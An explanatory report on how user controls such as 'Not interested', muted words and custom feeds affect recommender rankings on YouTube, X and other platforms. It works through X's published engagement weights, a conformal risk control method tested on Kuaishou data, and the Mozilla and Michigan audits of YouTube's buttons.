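# Do user controls on recommender systems change what people are shown?

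## Recommenders and the controls they offer

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos or posts, for each user. Recommender systems produce YouTube's homepage, TikTok's For You feed, the main feeds on Facebook and Instagram, and the For You tab on X. These platforms also offer user controls, meaning buttons, settings and text fields for changing the recommendations. A user can press "Not interested" on a video, mute a word, erase a viewing history or type a request in plain English. How much a control changes the feed depends largely on where its input enters the system.

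*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes three ways a post can reach people. In a subscription model, it reaches the author's followers. In a network model, it also reaches the followers of anyone who reshares it. In an algorithmic model, it reaches the people the software predicts will engage with it, whether or not they have heard of the author. Over two decades, platforms have moved from subscriptions to networks and then towards algorithms, though nearly all of them mix the three. Even when a feed contains only posts from a user's subscriptions, their order matters a great deal because users don't see them all. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

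### From candidates to a ranked feed

X has published an unusually full description of its pipeline, alongside a release of its For You code dated 15 May 2026. When someone opens the feed, the system fetches their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, which include recent posts from those accounts and posts found by searching the whole platform. For that search, a model turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry for each post, adds up the results, and retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

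The software then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing muted words. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability of fifteen reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, pressing "not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post. The system combines these estimates into a ranking score, the number that determines each candidate's place in the feed. A likely repost raises the score and a likely block lowers it. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, sorts the posts by score, takes the top of the list and does a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

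Facebook works in much the same order. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, the system collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed Pages, and a lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Other models predict how the user will react to each post, and the system scores and sorts them. It also tries to vary the mix so that several videos do not appear in a row.

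Recommenders use people's responses to the posts they are shown to choose what to show next. This is one reason platforms rank by predicted engagement. A company may ultimately want advertising revenue or loyal users, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, neither goal is much help in choosing one post for one person at a given moment. Engagement is more useful because the platform can see immediately whether and how the person engaged with each post.

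Recommender systems use two kinds of signal about what a person wants. An implicit signal is behaviour that the system treats as a sign of preference, such as watch time or skipping. An explicit signal is something the user does to state a preference, such as pressing "Not interested". YouTube says its main signals include watch history and search history, which are implicit, and likes, dislikes, "Not interested" presses and survey answers, which are explicit. Implicit signals can be very detailed. Meta counts the seconds a person has spent on status updates in the past 14 days, and the number of times in a week that they scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts. TikTok uses whether a person finishes a video as a signal, according to Netsafe's *Control your scroll*, a one-page guide to the app.

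The line between implicit and explicit signals is not perfectly clean (a comment can express delight or fury), but it matters for two reasons. First, implicit signals are more numerous. Somebody who scrolls past two hundred videos produces two hundred of them without trying, but produces an explicit signal only by stopping to press something. Second, people's behaviour and wishes can differ. People sometimes watch to the end a video that they would, if asked, prefer never to have seen. What they say when asked is their stated preference, and user controls are the main way for it to enter the system, alongside a great deal of data on behaviour. YouTube says its homepage relies primarily on watch history.

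### Five kinds of control

The controls on the major platforms in 2026 differ in what they act on. The most familiar ones act on a single item or its source. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* explains how to mark a video "Not interested" and then give a reason, either that the user has already watched it or that they don't like it. A separate menu entry is labelled "Don't recommend channel".

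Other controls act on a topic or a keyword. TikTok's *More ways to discover new content and creators you love* (2025) introduced Manage Topics, a panel for adjusting how often the feed includes each of more than ten subjects, such as travel, nature and sports. Your Algorithm, which Instagram launched in December 2025, is more open-ended. It shows users an AI-generated summary of the interests the system has inferred and lets them type in topics they want more or less of. By June 2026 the feature had spread from Reels, the app's short videos, to the whole app, according to later updates to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Facebook got a version in October.

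A user can also change the stored history that the system uses. YouTube lets people remove one video from their watch history, delete the whole history, or stop YouTube from recording it. If history is off and YouTube has little earlier history to use, the homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommended videos. Users can also delete all their stored "Not interested" feedback.

Some controls replace the whole feed. Facebook's "Following" tab shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first, with no recommended content. This is a non-profiled feed, meaning that the platform ranks it without using a profile of the individual user.

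The last kind of control is the survey answer. To measure "satisfaction, not just watch time", YouTube asks users to rate videos they have watched. Surveys are an unusual control because the platform chooses the question and when to ask it. They are included here because users' stated preferences can affect the ranking through them.

### Advising the ranker and bypassing it

How a control affects the ranker matters more than which of these five kinds it belongs to. Some controls add an input that the system weighs against everything else it has recorded. Others apply a fixed rule regardless of an item's score, or replace the ranker's ordering with a different one.

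X's pipeline has both a filter and a scoring stage. If a user mutes a word, the filter removes matching posts before scoring, so they are not shown however high their predicted engagement would be. The scoring stage uses fifteen estimates, one of which is the chance that the user would press "Not interested". A post that does badly on that estimate can still rank high because of the others. Blocking works at both stages. The filter removes posts by the blocked account, and the scoring stage estimates how likely the user is to block other authors and lowers their posts' scores accordingly.

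A control's label is a poor guide to whether the system treats it as a rule or as advice. "Don't recommend channel" sounds like an order, but YouTube describes it as a signal that the user probably did not enjoy the channel's content. Instagram's "Not interested" sounds milder but is stronger in one respect. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* says that after a user presses it, the system will stop showing posts from that author, which is a rule, and "will attempt to demote similar content", which is advice. TikTok is more explicit about the difference. Its topic settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely", while its keyword filters aim to keep matching videos out of the feed.

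Most of the bypassing controls restrict or remove posts that the platform would normally serve. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a study of feeds that users design for themselves, finds the same of existing tools in general. Fewer controls replace the platform's ranker with one the user chooses. This is easiest on Bluesky, a social network that gives outside developers the access they need to build feeds. Skyfeed and Graze let people there assemble a ranking from parts such as topic, keyword and author. In September 2026 the researchers Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta added MySky, which lets users inspect and change their feed (DiResta and Kramer, 2026, *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*).

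A control can also replace the ranker in only one feed. In an experiment open to English-language users in the United States, YouTube lets a person write a prompt, such as a request for guided meditations under ten minutes, and builds a separate feed from it. The ordinary Home feed remains, but videos watched in the custom feed go into the same watch history and may influence what Home shows.

### Four questions to ask of a control

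In this report, meaningful oversight means control that has a sizeable effect on what the user is shown, covers what the user meant, lasts, and lets the user check whether it worked.

The size of the change a control makes is the natural thing to measure first, but a control can make a large change and still disappoint the user. Suppose someone is tired of car crash videos and rejects the channel that keeps supplying them. If the channel vanishes, the change measured by that channel is as large as possible, but dozens of other channels may post crashes. Keyword filters have the same problem. Meta's *User Control*, a catalogue of its settings, gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat" or "steak" in the caption. That filter would miss a picture of a steak with no caption, and it would hide a recipe for mushrooms "better than steak". TikTok's newer filter is meant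 to reduce this problem by catching synonyms as well.

All of this assumes that the user knows what to ask for. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) criticises earlier research on user control for making that assumption. It points to people who only sense that something is wrong with their feed, for whom a long menu of topics is not much use.

Controls often have built-in time limits. Meta says that pressing "Show less" on Facebook "temporarily" lowers the score of a post and others like it, but doesn't say for how long. Meta's option to snooze suggested posts lasts 30 days, and YouTube's custom feed expires after 30 days without use. An effect can also fade without an official limit as later behaviour accumulates. Engadget's *Stop getting bad YouTube recommendations with 4 simple steps* warns that rejected recommendations may return after a while. This is a journalist's advice,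 not a measurement, but it shows why a test that ends on the day the user presses the button can mislead.

The last of the four is probably the hardest to satisfy. A feed changes from hour to hour whatever the user does, because new posts arrive and old ones drop out. To know what a button did, users would have to compare their feed with the one they would have got without pressing it, which they never see. Researchers get round this with an audit, in which outsiders give a system chosen inputs and record what comes out, usually with a comparison account that doesn't use the button. Ordinary users have no comparison account, but Instagram helps them somewhat by adding a label such as "From Running" to posts that a chosen topic brought in. This works only for requests to see more of something, because a request to see less leaves no post to label.

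Some evidence suggests that being able to check a control's effect matters to people. *PILOT* (2025) reports two studies of a working tool that lets people create their own Bluesky feeds. How well participants did with it depended on whether they could understand the preferences it had stored and confirm that these were changing the feed. More expressive controls were not enough. Satisfaction is no substitute for checking, because users may be satisfied with a control that does very little. According to *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, research has solidly established that control raises satisfaction even when it makes recommendations less accurate.

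### Steering a feed and overseeing the system

Even a control that passed all four tests would let a person oversee only their own feed, while the most consequential choices about a recommender apply to every account at once. Edelson (2025), in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, argues that a feed's output depends heavily on the goals its designers set. Designers decide, for example, whether to favour active commenting or passive watching, how narrowly to target each person's interests, and how much unfamiliar material to mix in. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and misleading thumbnails spread. It then switched to ranking by expected watch time, a change no viewer could have made by pressing "Not interested".

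Platforms can also shift what large numbers of people see with adjustments that nobody notices. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% left its reach almost unchanged, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures come from a simplified model, but a modest change to a platform's settings can determine whether a post circulates at all. Users' controls affect only their own accounts, so they can't change what their neighbours or their children's classmates are shown.

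Such a person would also struggle to find out how the system works because, as Edelson observes, the public can see almost nothing of these feeds except their final output. Edelson and two colleagues have proposed a "feed card", modelled on the nutrition label, that would list what a feed optimises for and which data it uses. The card would let people compare platforms, but each company would still choose its feed's goals.

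## How a "Not interested" press enters the ranking

On a platform that ranks by predicted engagement, a "Not interested" press usually works through one term of a long sum. The system multiplies the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight, a number that sets how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

Signs of annoyance have negative weights. A platform can add any reaction it is able to predict, including the answer to a survey question.

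Twitter, now X, published its weights in 2023, soon after releasing much of its recommendation code. Narayanan wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had done this before, though most use the same kind of formula. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online explainer. The software vendor PostEverywhere, citing Twitter's documentation from April 2023, gives −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. Negative feedback was a single category that covered requests to see less, blocks and mutes.

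Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 3% chance that they will reply. The like adds 0.05 (0.10 × 0.5) and the reply adds 0.405 (0.03 × 13.5), so the post scores 0.455 before penalties. A 0.1% chance of negative feedback subtracts 0.074, which leaves 0.381. At 0.5% the score falls to 0.085, and at about 0.61% the penalty cancels out the like and the reply entirely.

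### The weights since 2023

Those figures are out of date. Platforms adjust their weights often, which is why Twitter stored them separately from the code. Twitter had already changed the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a version in which a reply was worth 54 likes, compared with 27 under the weights above.

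X released a rebuilt ranking system in stages during 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* shows that the January code predicted four negative reactions separately ("not interested", block, mute and report). Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, that X added its working weights on 13 August. X has changed some of them since. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

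| Predicted reaction | April 2023 | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | not given |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one category with mute and block) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute author | see above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block author | see above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The effect of the "not interested" weight depends on the other weights in the sum. It grew by 29% between August and December, but the weight on a like grew by more, so "not interested" fell from 86.4 times the weight of a like to 78.7 times.

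The weights are public, but outsiders can't confirm that X's servers run the code it publishes, as several commenters pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. They could be right to worry, although X's vice president of product, Keith Coleman, said that people can run parts of the system themselves, including the ranker.

### What a press has to change

The weight for a report multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will report the post. The sum does not include the number of likes or reports the post has already received. X added a comment to the code explaining this the day after the August release, because many people had divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X also explained that the negative weights are so large because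 a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like. If a post has a 10% chance of a like and a thousandth of that chance of a report, the August weights add 0.05 to its score for the like and subtract 0.023 for the report.

A "Not interested" press likewise becomes part of the data about the user, rather than subtracting 43.2 or 55.72 from a score. The next time the system scores a similar post, the predicted chance of another press may be higher, and the press affects the score only through that rise. For example, suppose the user has just rejected a post like the one that scored 0.381 with the 2023 weights, where the weight on this prediction is −74. If the press raises the prediction from 0.1% to 0.5%, the score falls to 0.085 and the user probably won't see the post. If the prediction rises only to 0.12%, the score is 0.366 and the post may well keep its place.

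Pressing "Not interested" could also lower the predicted chance of a like or a reply, since the same model makes all of these predictions. This is a reasonable guess about how such models behave, but X has not published a figure for the effect.

Narayanan concluded from the high negative weight in 2023 that people could improve their feeds by spending a little time teaching the system what they didn't want. The weight alone can't establish that, because it doesn't show how much each press changes the prediction. X wrote of its rebuilt system that "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" (quoted by helloai in *X just open sourced its algorithm*), so no line of code specifies what a press does to similar posts. The model learned its response from past behaviour. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the live model's trained values and the way it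 assembles each user's history of actions among the things X withheld.

Even a score below zero doesn't remove a post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, found that X converts negative scores to a narrow range just above zero, which ranks those posts below any with a positive score. That should keep them out of a feed with plenty of candidates. X then makes adjustments unrelated to the user's complaints, such as multiplying scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

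### Where the signal can get lost

The best evidence on how rarely people press these buttons comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of its data from 2022, counting a press of either "Do not recommend" or "Report" as a flag. About 29% of users flagged anything, and the researchers kept 7,601 of them in their sample. These users watched an average of 7,417 videos each that month, but 60% flagged at most one video in a thousand, and more than 95% flagged at most one in a hundred.

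Watch data did little to fill the gap, because people skipped many of the videos they flagged and watched others to the end, much as they did with videos they didn't flag. Models that learn from negative feedback had to replace more of the list to reach the same target than models that ignore it, apparently because there were too few flags to learn from. The researchers had expected the models that use feedback to be better at screening out unwanted videos. About 8% of the users were shown a video they had already flagged.

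X's ranking sum also includes implicit signals. The 2023 formula apparently left out how long people linger on a post, but the August 2026 version adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, according to JOPR. Ten seconds would add 0.04, roughly what a 0.09% chance of "not interested" subtracts. The real balance depends on the predictions, but the weights alone show how a post that someone dislikes but looks at for a long time can keep its position.

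How the system judges similarity matters just as much. If the model ties a press mainly to the video or the channel, the person tired of car crashes will keep getting them from other channels. This is an inference, because neither X's weights nor its list of predicted reactions shows whether the model treats two posts about the same subject as similar. Audits can test this from outside, though two audits of YouTube's buttons produced different results on how well the buttons work.

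There is less evidence on whether the effect of a press fades. JOPR found that X describes each viewer by combining a lasting profile with recent activity, so an old press could drop out of the recent part but leave a trace of unknown size in the profile. Analytics Vidhya's *Inside X's Recommendation Algorithm* (2025) claims that under X's earlier code, a "not interested" press or a report penalised the author for three months in total. That is a second-hand reading of code X has since replaced, and it concerns the author's reach more than the feed of the person who pressed. Neither source measures relapse, the return of rejected content once an account starts watching it again.

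A press can also affect only the part of the app where the user made it. Meta describes Instagram's feed recommendations as a separate AI system with its own list of predictions, including how likely someone is to skip a post or open its author's profile. Separate rankers can share data, so Instagram may still use the press elsewhere, but users have no assurance that it does. According to Antipov, X explained in its August comment that a negative reaction counts for ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, and that the reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. The first rule makes it harder for a group to gang up on a post by sharing a link to it. It also means that when someone opens an annoying post from a chat and rejects it there, the rejection may not affect ranking.

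JOPR found that X stores up to 750 scored candidate posts for three minutes and can reuse them when the user refreshes the feed, without running the model again. Someone who presses "Not interested" and refreshes at once may get posts that X scored before the press, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the button didn't work.

### Filters that ignore the score

A hard filter, such as X's filter for muted words, avoids most of these problems because it involves no prediction. One entry is enough to remove matching posts, however much the user has watched on the subject, and its effect doesn't weaken as new behaviour accumulates.

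Muting an account on X, like blocking one, affects both the filter and the scores. The filter's effect is certain but limited to that account. The effect on similar authors' scores depends on the weight of −58.8 and on how much the model's prediction changes. This effect could be large or negligible, and nobody outside X can calculate it.

Some of the failures in the Kuaishou data look like ones a filter could have prevented. An app that checked candidates against a list of each user's flagged videos would not have shown people those videos again. But the list can't block an unwanted video that the user hasn't flagged yet. The system has to predict which videos will be unwanted, and it is difficult to make that prediction with any kind of guarantee.

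### Putting a ceiling on unwanted items

De Toni and colleagues propose using a statistical method called conformal risk control to limit the share of recommended videos that a user would flag. The user or platform sets the limit, for example 2%. The system scores every candidate and removes those below a cut-off. This doesn't change the ranker, so the method can be added to any existing recommender without retraining.

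To find the cut-off, the researchers set aside past data in which they already know what people flagged. They try out cut-offs on these data and measure what share of each user's list consists of flagged videos. They then choose the lowest cut-off that satisfies

(n × average flagged share + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ceiling

where n is the number of cases set aside. The extra 1 is a safety margin. It has the same effect as adding one more user who flags the entire list. With 999 cases and a ceiling of 2%, the average share in the past data has to be no higher than about 1.9%. As n grows, the margin shrinks.

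The guarantee is that the expected share of flagged videos in new recommendations will not exceed the ceiling. It holds for any ranker, although a bad one will have to remove more videos to meet it. The guarantee applies to the average, so one person's list can exceed the ceiling as long as others fall below it.

It also depends on several assumptions. The past and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of people and videos. Raising the cut-off must never increase the flagged share. People's dislikes must also stay stable, which is a strong assumption for someone who is using the control because their tastes have changed.

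Removing videos can leave the user with an empty page. Suppose a ranker gives an unwanted video a score of 5 and three acceptable ones a score of 1 each. Any cut-off high enough to remove the unwanted video also removes the other three. The researchers therefore tested a second version, which fills the gaps with videos that the user has seen before and didn't flag. This also assumes that people won't flag a video on a second viewing if they didn't flag it the first time. Some do, often after skipping the video the first time, so the method only brings back videos of which the user watched at least a minimum share.

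The tests used recorded Kuaishou data from 5,657 users and about 118,000 videos, with lists of 20 recommendations. Across four scoring models and both versions, the share of flagged videos was at or below the chosen ceiling. The version that only removed videos tended to remove more than necessary. The guarantee failed when the researchers brought back old videos without checking how long people had watched them. Requiring some watch time, however short, restored it, while stricter requirements left fewer videos to bring back.

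Removing or replacing unwanted videos made the lists less relevant. The researchers measured relevance with nDCG, which rewards a list for placing the most relevant items near the top, and recall, the share of all relevant items that make it onto the list. With removal alone, nDCG fell sharply as the ceiling on unwanted videos came down. It fell less with replacement, and recall fell with both methods. To get the share of unwanted videos down to zero, the system had to remove or replace the whole list. Replacement also shows people videos they have already seen, in an app where only 2.6% of the videos people watched were repeats. The researchers did not ask real users whether they would accept less relevant lists or repeated videos in exchange for fewer unwanted ones.

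This would still differ from a "Not interested" button. The user would set an outcome, and the system would have to work out how much to remove to reach it. However, it limits the share of videos that people would flag, and the same data show that people may flag few of the videos they dislike. Someone who skips fifty crash videos without flagging them adds nothing to the count of flagged videos.

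The single cut-off also fits individual users poorly. People who flag a lot have a disproportionate influence on it, so people who rarely flag may lose more videos than necessary. De Toni and colleagues suggest calculating a separate cut-off for each user who has supplied enough data. Most users would struggle to supply enough, because someone who watches the average 7,417 videos in a month and flags one in a thousand produces only about seven flags.

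## YouTube's buttons: two audits with different answers

Two groups of researchers tested YouTube's buttons in 2022. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that pressing "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations. A University of Michigan team found that it removed 88% of recommendations on an unwanted topic from the homepage. The two figures measure different things, and much of the gap probably comes from how many times the button was pressed on each account and what was watched afterwards.

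### A button that might do nothing

Mozilla ran its experiment from 2 December 2021 to 26 June 2022 with volunteers who installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter. It randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. For five of the groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's video player and recommendations. In four of these, pressing the button sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history, depending on the group. The fifth group had a placebo button that sent nothing to YouTube. The sixth group had no extra button, so that Mozilla could test whether an easier button gets more use.

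The placebo group is needed because recommendations can change for reasons unrelated to the button. Someone who rejects a video about a news event will probably see fewer such videos a month later even if the button does nothing, because the event is no longer in the news. A before-and-after comparison would attribute that drop to the button. People with the placebo button rejected videos for the same sorts of reasons as everyone else, so their later recommendations show what YouTube would have recommended without the signal.

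The experiment had 22,722 participants after Mozilla removed bots, scripts and a few people who behaved very unusually. Only 6,147 of them, roughly a quarter, ever rejected a video, so the comparison between buttons depends on that group. They rejected 30,314 videos in total, or about five each over up to seven months.

The groups were also less distinct than their names suggest. According to Mozilla's notes, the extension sent a "Dislike" when it couldn't send "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a removal request. Users can only remove a video from their history if they have watched it, so many rejections in the history group may have been dislikes.

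### What counted as a bad recommendation

When a participant rejected a video, Mozilla paired it with every video that YouTube recommended to that person afterwards. A pair was a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter that reports the results, gives the example of someone who rejects a video promoting vaccine scepticism and is then offered a cat video, a music video and another video promoting vaccine scepticism. That makes three pairs, one of them bad. The bad recommendation rate is

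bad recommendation rate = bad pairs / all pairs

which in this example is one third.

Twenty-four graduate students at the University of Exeter judged 44,434 pairs by hand. They followed a written policy under which videos could be similar in several ways, such as sharing a subject or a political opinion. This involves some judgement, since, as Mozilla pointed out, two videos about different computer games may look alike to someone with no interest in games but not to a fan. The students rated 22% of the pairs bad and 75% acceptable, and were unsure about the rest.

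Mozilla then used these labels to train a model that compares two videos' titles, descriptions, transcripts and channels. The model classified the rest of the roughly 163 million pairs. Mozilla's *Sharing our machine learning model for YouTube video similarity* reports that the model was about 93% accurate.

The table shows the results for the hand-labelled pairs. The rates come from Tubefilter's *Does disliking a video keep it out of your YouTube recommendations?* (2022), which mistakenly describes them as shares of participants. The reductions come from Mozilla's *Does this button work?* and differ slightly from reductions calculated from the rounded rates.

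| What the button sent | Bad recommendation rate | Reduction compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Removal from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

Mozilla calculated the rates in the table, including the placebo group's 39%, only for "high-risk" pairs. Across all pairs, the model's estimate for the placebo group was about 2.3%, because most of what YouTube recommends has nothing to do with any particular rejected video. Students labelled random pairs for the first few days, but at that rate only about two in every hundred would have been bad, meaning that the recommendation resembled the rejected video. Mozilla then switched to pairs with a wide range of predicted similarity. Many more of these were bad, though a smaller share than among the high-risk pairs.

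Mozilla had to rely on the hand labels for this comparison because the model was not accurate enough to detect small differences between the groups. If 23 pairs in 1,000 are bad, a button that prevents 11% of them prevents two or three bad pairs. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable pairs would add about ten false positives.

Mozilla acknowledges that the absolute rates are unrepresentative but maintains that the comparisons are valid. The ranking of the buttons should hold, but choosing pairs that are likely to be similar probably makes every button look weaker than it is. Suppose the placebo group has 1,000 ordinary pairs, 23 of them bad. Keeping all the bad pairs and only 36 of the acceptable ones gives a bad rate of 39% (23 / 59). If a button prevents half of the bad recommendations, the same selection would keep 11.5 bad pairs and about 36 acceptable ones, and the rate would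 be 24%. The measured reduction would be 38%, although the true one is 50%.

If the selection favoured similar pairs equally in every group, the true reductions would be about 16% for "Not interested" and 55% for "Don't recommend channel". This rough correction leaves most of the gap between 11% and 88%.

The 2.3% also understates how often a person might see unwanted videos, because it applies to only one rejected video at a time. If someone has rejected five videos on unrelated subjects, about 11% of their recommendations could resemble one of the five.

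"Don't recommend channel" is the most specific of the four buttons, so Mozilla also checked whether rejected channels came back. About 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group came from the same channel as the rejected video, compared with about 0.1% in the "Don't recommend channel" group. The button therefore prevented about three quarters of these recommendations, but a user would reasonably expect it to prevent all of them. Some participants may have gone back to a rejected channel through search, which could have led YouTube to recommend it again, but Mozilla thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

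Tubefilter raised two doubts about the study. The participants had chosen to install the extension, so they may not be typical YouTube users, and Mozilla's browser competes with Google's. Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair even with unusual volunteers, but the effects could differ among people who care less about their recommendations.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube said that Mozilla had misunderstood the buttons. In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, it said its controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. Mezha.Media reports that a YouTube spokeswoman, Elena Hernandez, also objected to what Mozilla counted as similar videos. She said "Not interested" removes a particular video, and "Don't recommend channel" stops YouTube from recommending a particular channel.

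This is partly fair. One of Mozilla's published examples of a bad recommendation was a video listing scary opening scenes from horror films, shown to someone who had rejected a video listing scary twist endings. That person may have been tired of horror, or may only have not wanted that one video. Mozilla conceded that pressing a button once should perhaps not suppress every future recommendation on a topic.

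But Mozilla's complaint was that the buttons reduced similar videos by very little, and a control can greatly reduce a topic without filtering it out. YouTube has also told users to expect more than the removal of one video. In February 2025, its page *Manage your recommendations & search results* advised people getting recommendations on an unwanted subject to remove a video on that subject from their history, because this "may reduce the chance of similar recommendations". YouTube had dropped that sentence by April 2026, but it still says that pressing "Not interested" helps to show what to avoid recommending in future, which suggests that the button is meant to do more than remove one video. The reply also doesn't explain why rejected channels sometimes came back.

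### Forty rounds against one topic

The Michigan researchers Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested whole topics directly in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They used sock puppets, which are automated accounts that imitate users and let researchers control what each account does. They started 140 over five days in August 2022, and 139 ran successfully.

Each sock puppet had one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism (atheists who actively criticise religion), the US political left or the US political right. It watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, from a list of channels on its topic taken from earlier studies. It then tried 40 times to remove the topic from its recommendations, using the same strategy each time. At the start, after the 40 videos and after the 40 attempts, the researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on its homepage and the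 top ten beside a video on the topic.

They compared seven strategies, with five sock puppets for each combination of strategy and topic. In the "Not interested" strategy, the sock puppet loaded the homepage, pressed the button on the first video from a listed channel, and refreshed the page. If the homepage had no such video, it only refreshed. Each sock puppet could therefore press the button at most 40 times, and it made fewer presses if videos from the listed channels soon stopped appearing.

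All 35 sock puppets on a topic ran at the same time. The researchers drew five sets of videos per topic and used the same five for every strategy, so every strategy started from the same viewing histories. Watching the videos was enough to raise the topic's average share of the homepage from 2% to 20% for the alt-right, 11% to 37% for antitheism, 6% to 28% for the left and 9% to 29% for the right.

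The next table shows the topic's share of the homepage before and after the 40 repetitions. The last column shows the average percentage change across the four topics.

| Strategy | Alt-right | Antitheism | Left | Right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "Not interested" | 18% → 0% | 42% → 2% | 28% → 10% | 26% → 2% | −88% |
| Delete watched videos from history | 20% → 0% | 32% → 24% | 30% → 0% | 24% → 4% | −77% |
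| Press "Don't recommend channel" | 28% → 10% | 44% → 22% | 30% → 16% | 36% → 24% | −49% |
| Dislike watched videos | 20% → 4% | 30% → 10% | 24% → 28% | 32% → 16% | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | 12% → 8% | 34% → 22% | 32% → 18% | 26% → 16% | −38% |
| Open and dislike recommended videos | 20% → 8% | 42% → 14% | 32% → 24% | 26% → 34% | −30% |
| Only refresh the homepage | 20% → 22% | 32% → 38% | 20% → 34% | 32% → 42% | +32% |

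For "Not interested", the fall from 18% to 0 is a reduction of 100%. The fall from 42% to 2% is 95.2%, from 28% to 10% is 64.3%, and from 26% to 2% is 92.3%. The average is

(100 + 95.2 + 64.3 + 92.3) / 4 ≈ 88%

"Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were the only strategies that produced a statistically significant reduction in all four topics.

These percentages come from very few videos. Five sock puppets got ten recommendations each, so one video out of the 50 is 2 percentage points. Across the four topics, the number of on-topic videos in the "Not interested" group fell from 57 out of 200 to 7. That is a large fall, but differences between topics, for example between the political left (14 videos down to 5) and the political right (13 down to 1), could easily be chance.

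"Not interested" also reduced recommendations from on-topic channels on which the sock puppets had not pressed it. At the end, Liu and colleagues found no homepage videos from the channels on which they had pressed it, and at most 10% of recommendations came from other channels on the topic. "Don't recommend channel" largely stopped recommendations from rejected channels but left much of the topic in place. After 40 rounds, 0% to 2% of recommendations came from rejected channels, and 16% to 24% came from on-topic channels that the sock puppets had not yet rejected. (This breakdown gives slightly higher totals for some groups than the main results.)

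Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" nearly filtered out three of the four topics, so YouTube's system can respond to a topic, despite what the spokeswoman said about individual videos. Liu and colleagues share some of YouTube's concern about filtering by topic, because people could use the buttons to avoid political views they disagree with.

However, no strategy had a significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. After 40 rounds of "Not interested", the share of antitheist videos there had risen from 40% to 48%, and the share of political left videos was still 44%. For this test, the researchers always loaded the same video, which came from the unwanted topic. YouTube says that the playing video is its main signal for suggesting the next one. In an earlier audit, Tomlein and colleagues reduced conspiracy videos beside the playing video by having accounts watch debunking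 videos, but they also switched the playing video to a debunking one before the final measurement. Liu and colleagues suspect that the playing video matters more than anything the user did beforehand.

### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The Mozilla participants who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, possibly on five different subjects. A Michigan sock puppet had up to 40 chances to reject the same topic in one sitting. To see how much this could matter, suppose that every press removes 11% of whatever remains of a topic. The share left after 18 presses is

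0.89^18 ≈ 0.12

or a reduction of 88%. Neither audit shows that presses add up in this way, and Liu and colleagues do not report how many presses each sock puppet made. But the calculation shows that a button with a weak effect per press could still clear a homepage well within 40 rounds.

Repetition may also make it clearer what the viewer means. One press on a video about a politician could mean that the viewer dislikes the politician, the channel or politics in general, or has already seen the video. Twenty presses on different channels that share one political outlook are much less ambiguous.

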